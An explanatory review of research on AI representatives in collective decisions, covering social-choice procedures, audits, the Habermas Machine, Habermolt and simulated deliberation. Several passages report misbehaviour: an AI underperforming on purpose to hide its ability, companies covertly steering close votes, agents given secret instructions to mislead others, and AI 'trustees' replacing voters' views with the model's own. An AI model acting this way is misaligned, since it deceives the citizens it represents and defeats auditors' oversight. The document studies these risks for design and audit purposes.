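Citizens can also influence a result by withholding information. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who cannot lie but choose how much to reveal. Each wants the decision to be at a particular point on a line. Both representatives start from the same guess, μ, about what people want. If a member reveals a share α of their information, the representative on average reports

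λ(α) × true preference + (1 − λ(α)) × μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. The group decision is the average of the two reports. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the cost of revealing information, which is infinite for full disclosure.

In equilibrium, nobody reveals everything, and people whose preferences are close to μ reveal nothing. When Alice and Bob are on the same side of μ, each relies on the other to make the effort. When they are on opposite sides, they compete, and each reveals more in response to the other. The table applies the formulas from the researchers' simulations, λ = α and a cost of −ln(1 − α), to a scale from 0 to 10, with the AI's starting guess at 5.

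| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision with representatives | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 67% | 67% | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 89% | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 81% | 0% | 6.2 | 6.5 |

When Alice and Bob agree, they get a worse decision than they would in person, because both representatives are still partly guessing and err in the same direction. When they disagree, the errors offset each other. In the last row, Bob tells his representative nothing and still gets closer to what he wants than he would by attending, because the AI's guess already matches his view.

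Chen and colleagues prove that representatives never reduce the total squared distance, since the average of the true preferences already minimizes it. Delegation still lowers the group's total loss if the effort of attending in person is greater, for each member, than the squared gap between the two decisions plus the average loss from revealing information. In the first row, that threshold is 1 + 1.1 = 2.1.

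The problem would probably be worse in a city, where each person has less influence on the average. If 20 people all wanted 8, then under the same formulas nobody would reveal anything, and the decision would be the AI's guess of 5. A system that learned from existing data, as Hidalgo proposes, would require less effort, but some people would object to the loss of privacy. If members could lie, averaging would also give them a reason to exaggerate, as it did in the park example.

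### Companies that run many representatives

One citizen rarely decides a vote, but a company that controls thousands of ballots might. Suppose a million people vote independently, each equally likely to choose either of two options. If a company directs 100 of the ballots to the option it prefers, that option's chance of winning rises from 50% to 54%. With 1,000 ballots the chance is 84%, and with 3,000 it is 99.9%.

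Among a million voters, a group becomes powerful under nearly all common voting rules when it has roughly 1,000 members, the square root of the number of voters. Earlier researchers had shown that a group much smaller than the square root can almost never change the result, while a much larger one can almost always elect any option it likes. Mossel and colleagues prove that the group's power increases smoothly in between. These results assume that people vote independently and that every option has a real chance of winning. If the public were instead split 60 to 40, a company whose customers had the same views as everyone else would need to control about 17% of the representatives to reverse the result.

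A company could also steer only the closest votes, which would barely affect its average accuracy. Outsiders are another risk. Gudiño-Rosero finds that AI systems that summarise a group's views can be vulnerable to contributions written to distort the summary.

### Audits and competition

Catching a company that steers its representatives by asking citizens how they would have voted takes a large survey. Suppose the representatives are wrong 20% of the time, equally often in both directions, and a company switches a further 1% of the city's ballots from one option to the other. That would reverse a vote of 50.5% to 49.5%, but an auditor would have to ask about 8,000 residents before they could clearly distinguish the shift from the ordinary errors.

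An auditor could more cheaply run an approved copy of the model on the same data and check that it casts the same ballots, but would need access to private data, and any bias in the approved copy would remain. The company would also have to report every change to the model. Dube proposes certificates that apply to one version of a system, with new tests once its behaviour drifts by more than a set amount. These certificates limit how much people can gain by misreporting to their representatives. Certifying that a representative serves its citizen and not the company that runs it is still an open problem.

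An AI system might also perform badly on purpose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study incentives for AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their framework, an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, so a good test result is more informative than a poor one. A representative that predicts one neighbourhood's votes badly may be unable to do better, or it may be hiding its ability.

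Competition could help citizens even if no company fully shares their aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each system promotes patients' recovery but also favours its own company's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so averaging the companies' aims cancels out these biases. The paper proves that a user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the companies' aims is close to the user's own. In one version, which resembles Hidalgo's marketplace, the user tests all the systems and relies on the best one.

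That condition fails if every company leans the same way, for example against a tax on AI companies. Citizens also have less reason than the doctor to compare systems carefully, because each controls only one ballot in a million. If 100 companies shared a million representatives equally, each would still run 10,000, which is ten times the square root of the number of voters.

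## Who writes the options and chooses the rule

Most of the representatives described so far vote on a list of options that somebody else wrote. With a fixed list, engineers know which preferences a representative has to predict, and an auditor can ask citizens about the same options. But whoever writes the list, or decides the order of the votes, can change the outcome even if every representative predicts preferences perfectly.

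Suppose three citizens must decide what to build on an empty site.

| Citizen | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | Pool, library, park, small park |
| Ben | Library, park, small park, pool |
| Carla | Park, small park, pool, library |

Without the small park, the options form a majority cycle like the one described earlier. The library beats the park, the pool beats the library, and the park beats the pool, so whichever option the chair leaves until last wins. If the chair starts with the library against the park, for example, the pool wins.

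Suppose the chair uses that order, and somebody adds the small park as the last item. The pool beats the library as before, but then loses to the small park by two votes to one. The city builds the small park, although all three citizens prefer the full-sized one.

A list can also leave out the best option. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. A compromise might have had much more support.

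The earlier accounting of losses compared each outcome with W*, the value of the best option on the list. If V* is the value of the best option that anyone could have written, the list causes a further loss of V* − W*. An audit of the ballots can't measure this loss, because nobody has voted on the missing options.

### A system that writes its own options

Fish and colleagues use language models to look for the missing options. They want a slate of k statements that represents the range of opinion among n people, who have described their views in their own words. Their system sends the models two kinds of query.

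A discriminative query predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. AI representatives usually make this kind of prediction, but here the statement may be new. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, the query maximizes the lowest rating that any member gives. If r is 1, it may return a statement that pleases only one person.

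The selection procedure has four steps, here for the case where k divides n evenly:

1. Use a generative query, with r = n/k, to write a statement for the people who do not yet have one.
2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people who like it most, match them to it and set them aside.
4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This condition requires that people can be matched to the slate's statements, with equal numbers per statement, so that no large group has a justified complaint. With n people and k statements, a group of at least n/k people has a justified complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all of them rate their assigned statements below that level.

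Suppose six residents rate statements about transport from 0 to 6. They will get a slate of two statements, so each statement represents three people.

| Statement | Rating by each of four bus users | Rating by each of two drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Build a bus lane | 6 | 0 |
| Add parking | 0 | 6 |
| Improve transport | 3 | 3 |

The procedure picks the bus lane first, since at least three people rate it 6, and sets three bus users aside. The remaining bus user and the two drivers can agree only on "Improve transport", which completes the slate. The two drivers would prefer a statement about parking, but a complaint requires three people. A slate with "Improve transport" on it twice would give the four bus users a justified complaint, because they all rate it 3 and would rate the bus lane 6.

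The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, which is much stronger than a guarantee about a fixed list. But the proof assumes that both kinds of query are perfect. If the model failed to generate the statement about the bus lane, the procedure would choose "Improve transport" twice. Every predicted rating of that statement could be correct, so an auditor who checked only the discriminative queries would find nothing wrong.

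A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. If each generative query can cover only a group somewhat smaller than n/k, no procedure can guarantee balanced justified representation. Each small group might have a niche statement that its members like as much as a popular one, so the model might never return the popular one. Fish and colleagues show that querying a random sample solves this problem if opinions are not too complex. As with Qiu's bounds, the sample size does not depend on the population size.

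### A pilot on abortion policy

For a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024 and used GPT-4o for both kinds of query. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings on a seven-point scale were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

The generative query was harder. GPT-4o could write a good consensus statement for a given group but struggled to find people who were likely to agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering method to form the groups. In random groups of four, a generated statement had a higher minimum predicted rating than any of the members' own statements 61% of the time. The ratings were predicted because the participants never saw the generated statements.

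The researchers then produced a slate of five statements and showed it to 100 new people. They matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

This is an impressive result, but a simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o the written answers of the first 100 participants and asked for five representative statements in a single request. Of the new participants, 78 put their statement from this slate in the top two categories. The researchers also looked for justified complaints by testing each slate against the other's statements. The largest group that preferred a missing statement in the required way had five members for the new procedure's slate and nine for the simpler one, both well below the 20 needed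 for a violation. The selection procedure therefore seems to have added only a little to what GPT-4o could do by itself with the written answers.

### What happens when the queries are inaccurate

The proof says nothing about a model that answers the queries only roughly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, allow for four kinds of error:

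| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | The largest error in a predicted rating |
| δ | How many rating levels the supporters of a written statement may fall short of the level requested |
| γ | The share of the achievable number of supporters that a written statement is sure to get |
| μ | The share of the word limit that the model makes full use of |

They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words, and give each group a share of those words proportional to its size. If nine people hold one view and a tenth person holds the opposite view, two statements of equal length would make the views look equally common. The new condition would give 90% of the words to the majority's view.

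With perfect queries, no group large enough for its share of the words to cover a statement has a justified complaint. With imperfect queries, the guarantee covers only groups at least 1/(γμ) times that size, and only complaints in which the ratings of the assigned and preferred statements differ by more than 2β + δ levels. The rating error β counts twice because the procedure may overrate the statement it assigns to someone and underrate the one they would have preferred.

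If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, the theorem does not rule out a group 39% larger than the usual threshold rating its own statement 3 ("well") and another 6 ("exceptionally"). Setting β to 1 may be optimistic, because GPT-4o's error of 0.93 in the abortion survey was an average, while β is the largest error on any prediction.

The paper proves that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ, and that the dependence on γ and μ is also close to the best possible. These are worst-case results, and the paper's simulations with random errors produced much smaller violations.

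They also built a working version with GPT-4o, called PROSE, and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's average ratings ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. Between 5% and 19% of sampled alternative statements revealed a violation for PROSE, compared with 13% to 68% for the others.

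The ratings of these slates came from a second, more elaborate GPT-4o prompt, not from people, and the researchers treated them as the truth. On reviews of an obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the reviews scored 3.15, against 3.39 for PROSE, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model can sometimes write a plausible slate from common opinions about a topic, without representing anyone in particular.

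### One statement for everybody

A slate can give different groups their own statements, but some decisions require a single text. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that such a text should come from the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the statements that no group of voters can block. A group with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − t of all statements.

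Suppose ten people choose among ten drafts. Seven of them rank draft X first, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The other three all rank the same eight drafts above X. These three can still block X, because they need to agree that more than 70% of the drafts are better than X, and they agree that 80% are.

When the number of possible statements is infinite, Chooi and colleagues weight each one by the probability that a chosen source, such as a language model, would write it. They make blocking harder by raising the threshold from 1 − t to 1 − t + ε. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement measures how far that statement is from common ground, and 0 is the best score.

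Their algorithm has the model write a batch of statements. It then picks a citizen at random, deletes the statement that this citizen likes least, and repeats until one statement is left. With probability at least 1 − δ (here the permitted chance of failure), no group can block that statement at the chosen ε, as long as the batch contains on the order of

(1/ε²) × log(1/(εδ))

statements. The number doesn't depend on the size of the population, and the researchers prove that no method can do much better.

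For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements. A batch of 30 would have a 95% chance of containing an acceptable statement, but identifying it reliably takes many more. Few citizens would read thousands of drafts to find the worst one, so a procedure on that scale would need AI representatives.

Much smaller batches worked well in simulations. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to play 100 invented people, write a statement for each and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. They did this for six political topics and tested each voting rule on a random 20 people and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto procedure similar to the algorithm had an average score of 0.0008, where lower is better. The Borda count had the best score among the standard rules, at 0.0075. The Schulze method scored 0.0108. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is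 one, and an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine uses it. Instant-runoff voting scored 0.0203. Plurality scored 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609).

The veto procedure and the four standard rules placed in the same order on all six topics. The Borda count probably did well because a statement loses points when people rank it low.

The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement directly. This worked well for a mixed electorate but badly when all the voters were conservative, as the scores for abortion show:

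| Method | Mixed electorate | Conservative electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model sees the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model sees the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because developers train models to suit the general population. So a city with unusual views would have reason to worry about a model writing its compromises, even if the model had everyone's rankings.

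Under the veto procedure, the model can still influence the result through the statements it writes. Suppose 60% of citizens prefer every statement in favour of a bus lane to every statement against it, and the other 40% prefer the reverse. If 70% of the model's statements are in favour, supporters can block every statement against the lane, and the winning statement is in favour. If 70% are against, opponents can block every statement in favour, because a group of 40% can do this when more than 60% of the statements are against. The winning statement is then against the lane, although nobody's preferences have changed.

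Chooi and colleagues recognise that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to voters. One of their suggestions, which they used in their simulations, is to pick a random citizen for each statement and have the model write from that citizen's perspective. In the bus lane example, about 60% of the statements would then be in favour. But this requires accurate representatives, and any bias in them would affect both the options and the votes.

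### Leaving the choice of rule to the model

Somebody also has to choose the rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what language models do when two people ask for a joint recommendation and their ratings alone don't settle it. In one case, the ratings of five options were as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
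| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Adding up the ratings favours C, which has the highest total, 10 points. Protecting the less satisfied person favours D, which has the highest minimum rating, with neither person rating it below 4.

Du gave 2,000 sets of ratings to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Half of the sets were random numbers and half came from real film ratings. In 1,200 of the sets, the two rules picked different options. Each model received every set with each of three instructions. One didn't mention the choice of rule, another told the model to consult the users if reasonable methods disagreed, and the third let the model choose the method.

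When the instructions didn't mention a rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the 1,200 conflicts. When users kept the choice, the models almost always explained which option each method would favour and asked the users to decide. Only one of 3,600 responses recommended an option. When users delegated the choice, the models always made a recommendation, but they did not agree on which option to recommend. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the option with the highest total.

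| Model | Random ratings, rule not mentioned | Random ratings, choice delegated | Film ratings, rule not mentioned | Film ratings, choice delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so lack of ability does not explain the differences. The models also did not follow a stable rule of their own, since repeating an identical request changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

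The test involved only two people at a time, with explicit ratings on a shared scale, so it does not show how a model would combine the views of a whole city. But it does point to a risk when a language model is itself the aggregation rule, like the mediator that Jarrett and colleagues used. A city that replaced one model with another might change its voting rule without knowing it. At least for explicit ratings, this seems fairly easy to prevent. The city can tell the model which rule to use, since current models can follow it, or run the rule in ordinary software.

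### Whether one model can do both jobs

Generative social choice can look like a success for modular design. The theorems specify what the queries have to achieve, so engineers can improve the model without changing the proof. Fish and colleagues call their theoretical results "future-proof" for this reason. Boehmer and colleagues go further and work out how much each kind of error weakens the guarantee, so engineers can see where improvements would help most.

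But the queries depend on the rule. The original procedure needs a statement with the highest possible rating at a given rank among the group's ratings, while the sequel needs the statement that the most people rate above a given level. The veto procedure needs only random drafts and each citizen's least favourite. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Engineers can work on the model separately once they know which queries it must answer, but somebody has to choose the procedure first.

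Some designs write the options and aggregate the preferences in a single process. The system in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each token in a statement (a word or part of a word) as a public decision and applies a fairness rule to it. An auditor therefore can't test the aggregation rule on a finished list of options.

A more serious problem is that the same model often predicts people's preferences and writes the statements meant to satisfy them. If GPT-4o misunderstands a religious minority, for example, it may write a poor statement for them and also predict that they will like it, so neither error would reveal the other.

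Choosing the best of several drafts makes this worse. Suppose ten drafts are equally good, but the representatives share an error in rating each one, with a standard deviation of half a point across drafts. If the errors follow a bell curve, the draft with the highest predicted rating will seem, on average, about 0.8 points better than it is. Testing the representatives on randomly chosen statements would not reveal this, because the system chooses the statement with the highest predicted rating.

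*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that relies even more heavily on simulated people. A chatbot answers a contested question by consulting perhaps 10 simulated people out of 1,000, and their replies serve as the options. The researchers prove that the chosen replies approximately represent the whole population, but the guarantee weakens as the gap between the simulated people and the real ones grows. Because the researchers had no data on how real people would rate the replies, their experiments could measure only how well the replies represented the other simulated people.

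On balance, these systems support a limited form of modular design. Engineers can build and test the parts separately once somebody has fixed the procedure. Besides accurate predictions about existing options, they need evidence that the model writes the options people would want, and that evidence can't come from the model's own predictions.

Fish and colleagues suggest getting that evidence through a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and the slate would stand only if none of those statements revealed a justified complaint. If one did, the organisers could choose a slate from the statements people had voted on. In the transport example, a single bus user would expose the fault by submitting "Build a bus lane", because all four would rate it 6.

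The check works only if a participant thinks of the missing statement. It also takes time, since each of the 100 people in the abortion pilot would have had to read about 100 statements. A city could instead ask each person to rate the slate and a few of the other statements, and accept some sampling error.

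## Whether AI can represent the views people would reach after deliberation

When people rate a slate of statements, they reveal what they want now. Supporters of deliberation care instead about people's considered preferences, meaning what they would want after discussion and reflection. If AI could predict those preferences, a city might get some of the benefits of deliberation without asking everybody to spend a weekend on every decision. But the predictions would sometimes contradict what citizens say today.

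### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about how far a representative may depart from constituents' wishes. A delegate does what constituents want, while a trustee does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his work. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research treats AI representatives as delegates by scoring them on how well they match people's stated preferences.

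An AI representative that predicts what its citizen would think after deliberation resembles a trustee, since it may vote against the citizen's present opinion. But it is still a delegate in that it has to match the citizen's own view, even though the citizen has not reached that view yet. If Ana opposes a bus lane but would support it after a weekend of discussion, her representative should vote for the lane, even if the lane would be bad for her.

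An auditor can test a prediction of Ana's considered preference by recording it, inviting her to a real deliberation and asking for her view afterwards. No survey can settle whether a trustee has judged her interests correctly, because people disagree about what her interests are.

The view a person would reach after deliberation can depend on how the deliberation is run. Ana might reach one view after a weekend with expert speakers and another after an hour of exchanging written comments, so her considered preference is not fully defined until someone specifies the procedure. Separability in meaning therefore fails for an AI that represents considered preferences, before anyone has chosen an aggregation rule.

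The auditor should also compare the predictions with a baseline that assumes nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30% of people switch sides on a yes-or-no question. A delegate that repeats everybody's original answer will match 70% of the final answers. A representative that predicts the right number of switches but picks who switches at random will match 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the switches in each direction cancel out, both methods could get the total right, so a test of population accuracy might not distinguish them.

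Fulay and colleagues compared AI delegates with AI trustees. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, the trustee chose the vote with the higher value of

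w × short-term utility + (1 − w) × long-term utility

Suppose a "yes" vote scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while a "no" vote scores 60 and 50. If w, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.8, the trustee votes no, by 58 to 46. If w is 0.2, it votes yes, by 64 to 52. Whoever sets w can therefore change the vote without changing any estimate about the citizen.

On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards each model's default position, the one it took with no voter to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 63% under delegates to 83% under trustees for GPT-4o, and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

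On policies with a strong expert consensus, the trustees moved towards the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's default position already matched the experts' on these policies. The trustees may have worked out what was good for each voter, or they may have replaced the voter's opinion with the model's. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and it had no real voters who could deliberate and report their conclusions. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters, so a city that used such trustees would overrule some groups more than others.

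### How much deliberation changes people's views

In 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues ran a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room with more than 500 American voters. They also surveyed a control group that did not take part, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of events in the news. The participants' views on policy became considerably less polarised.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Small groups discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions with an AI mediator. The researchers found some evidence that participants' views shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

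| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, so these shifts probably came more from other people's reasons than from new facts.

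A South Korean poll in 2017 asked whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among panel members who took a side, 57.0% supported resuming construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. A prediction that nobody would change their mind would have been about 2 points too low in South Korea, but 15 points too low on prisons in the UK. Predicting well therefore requires identifying the issues on which deliberation matters.

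### The Habermas Machine

The mediator in the British assembly was the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five, in the following steps:

1. Each person writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
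4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several candidates.
5. The people rank the candidates themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner, the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

The reward model serves as an AI representative only when it selects which drafts people see. Its errors could keep a good draft from the group, but people still vote on the drafts it selects. It also predicts how someone with a given opinion will react to a statement, not how that opinion will change. The machine helps people form considered preferences without predicting what those preferences will be.

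Tessler and colleagues' experiments involved 5,734 participants in total. Groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were trained participants, not professionals. People preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. In a separate test, revisions based on the critiques did better than revisions that ignored them, so people were not simply favouring whichever statement came last.

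The machine also increased agreement within groups, widening the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of an issue by about 8 percentage points. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Minority views had a weight of 29% in the initial statements, in line with the minority's average size, and 36% in the revised statements.

An earlier version of the system offers a rare test of whether the aggregation rule made any difference. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a reward model that gave each draft a score for each person. They combined the n scores u₁, …, uₙ with the formula

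W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

W is the average score when α is 0 and the geometric mean when α is 1, and it gets closer to the lowest score as α grows. Suppose three people would give a divisive statement scores of 7, 7 and 1, and a bland one 4 each. Ranking by average score puts the divisive statement first, by 5 to 4, while ranking by lowest score puts the bland one first, by 4 to 1.

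The choice of α made no reliable difference to how participants rated the statements. In the only result that was unlikely to be due to chance, drafts with the highest average score did better for the least satisfied person than drafts selected to protect that person.

Removing the ranking step did reduce agreement. The effect was about a third as large as that of fine-tuning the model on highly rated statements, and about three quarters as large on unfamiliar topics. Since the ranking step includes both the predictions and the rule, the two tests together suggest that the predictions mattered more than the rule.

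Another possible explanation is that drafts by the same model are so alike that every rule picks something similar. Bakker and colleagues suggest that drafts with a high average score already satisfied dissenters fairly well. Prediction errors could also hide a real difference between the rules, because a rule that protects the least satisfied person relies on one predicted score, while errors in an average partly cancel out. The choice of rule could therefore still matter for a divided city choosing among very different policies.

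### Criticism of machine-made consensus

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method does too little to protect minorities. Tessler and colleagues chose the method partly because it is designed to keep near-identical options from affecting the result. But suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If 51% of the group prefer the insult, it wins. Under the proportional veto core described earlier, the other 49% could block it, because they agree that 99% of the statements are better. The extra weight that minority views received in the British experiments was an average across many groups, so no particular minority is guaranteed it.

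Other critics question whether deliberation should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to end in consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, goal and aggregation method always reflects some view of what deliberation is for.

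*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by several of the machine's developers, defines common ground more modestly, as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement of common ground can also clarify what the group disagrees about before a vote or negotiation. This answers part of the criticism, but it means that people can endorse a statement without holding a considered preference for a policy. The city would still have to collect considered preferences and choose a rule for combining them.

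### Sending an AI representative to deliberate

The Habermas Machine requires people to write opinions and critiques. Habermolt, a public website, lets AI representatives do most of this work. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's design as a loop of representation, aggregation and revision.

An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory. It checks for new discussions at intervals the user chooses, and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. In each discussion it writes an opinion, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site picks the winner using the Schulze method. When somebody adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and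 the site recalculates the result.

At the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, respectively). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests that the models' own views were replacing some of the users' views, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who chose to do them may have differed from those who didn't.

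Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement for ten discussions. The site's own method scored highest for representing the agents' views. Another aggregation rule applied to the same rankings did nearly as well, which fits the earlier finding about α. But language models judged the statements by reading the agents' opinions and memories, so a statement could score well by reflecting an agent's mistakes. The two judges also disagreed with each other. One preferred statements from a model instructed to be specific over a baseline 26% of the time, while the other preferred them 87% of the time.

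Revision could connect the agents' discussion to the user's considered view, because a user might read the winning statement, reconsider and edit the agent's opinion. But only 8 of 91 users had revised one. The site also has no way to distinguish edits that correct an agent's mistake from edits that reflect a change of mind. An auditor would need that distinction, because only corrections are evidence of a representation error.

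Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that an interviewer can influence the answer. A parent might lean towards a social media ban when asked about children's mental health and against it when asked about the power of the state. Low and Duys also accept that people sharpen their views by arguing, and may lose that skill if they send an agent. They respond that Habermolt is for people who would otherwise be absent. This is a reasonable argument for wider participation, but it gives less support to the claim that the agents represent considered preferences.

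### Simulated and real deliberation

Jang and colleagues tested directly whether AI agents reach the same conclusions as people who deliberate. With each of six language models, including GPT-6-sol, they built 498 agents from respondents' answers to the first survey in the South Korean nuclear poll. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated for three rounds in groups of six.

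| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | AI agents in favour, across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After receiving information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberating | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The closest model was wrong by 10 points, whereas using the panel's original answers as the prediction would have been wrong by only 2. When the researchers also told the agents their respondents' real original answers, the final figures moved to between 43% and 54%, mainly because agents tended to keep the side they were given.

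The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the real panel had three days with experts and moderators, and the agents knew little about each person. But more information doesn't always help. In a separate test with invented Korean citizens, the model's answers to eight policy questions differed from national surveys by an average of 30 points when it had only demographic details, and 31 points when it also had a life story.

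The debates looked convincing, in that agents responded to one another more as the rounds went on, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides in debates on those eight questions. To find out why, the researchers repeated the debates with agents that could see only their own earlier comments. For five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place on average as in the original debates. For GPT-6-sol, it also made little difference on most questions whether the agents all began on the same side or were evenly split. Most of the movement therefore seems to have come from the models rather than from the exchange of reasons.

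An auditor reading the transcripts could easily miss this, because groups in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as well as the others on nearly every measure of discussion quality.

Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be more useful for finding arguments that people should consider, although they had no data on real arguments to test this. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025), in *A replica for our democracies?*, propose using simulations to compare designs for deliberation, such as different ways of selecting or guiding participants. This requires a simulation to respond to a change in design roughly as people would. If its agents reach the same views whether or not they hear one another, its results could be misleading about how to organise a discussion.

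### Yielding to other agents

To predict a citizen's considered preferences, an agent must be able to change its vote, but it should do so only when the citizen would. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads the answers of five others before making a final decision. The questions had known answers, and some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a wrong one.

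Most models withstood one or two misleading agents, but accuracy fell sharply when three of the five agents argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Longer arguments and more capable opponents also reduced accuracy. Most of these models are now old, but a reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

Jang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. They gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. When the argument was presented as the agent's own earlier comment, 81% to 93% switched.

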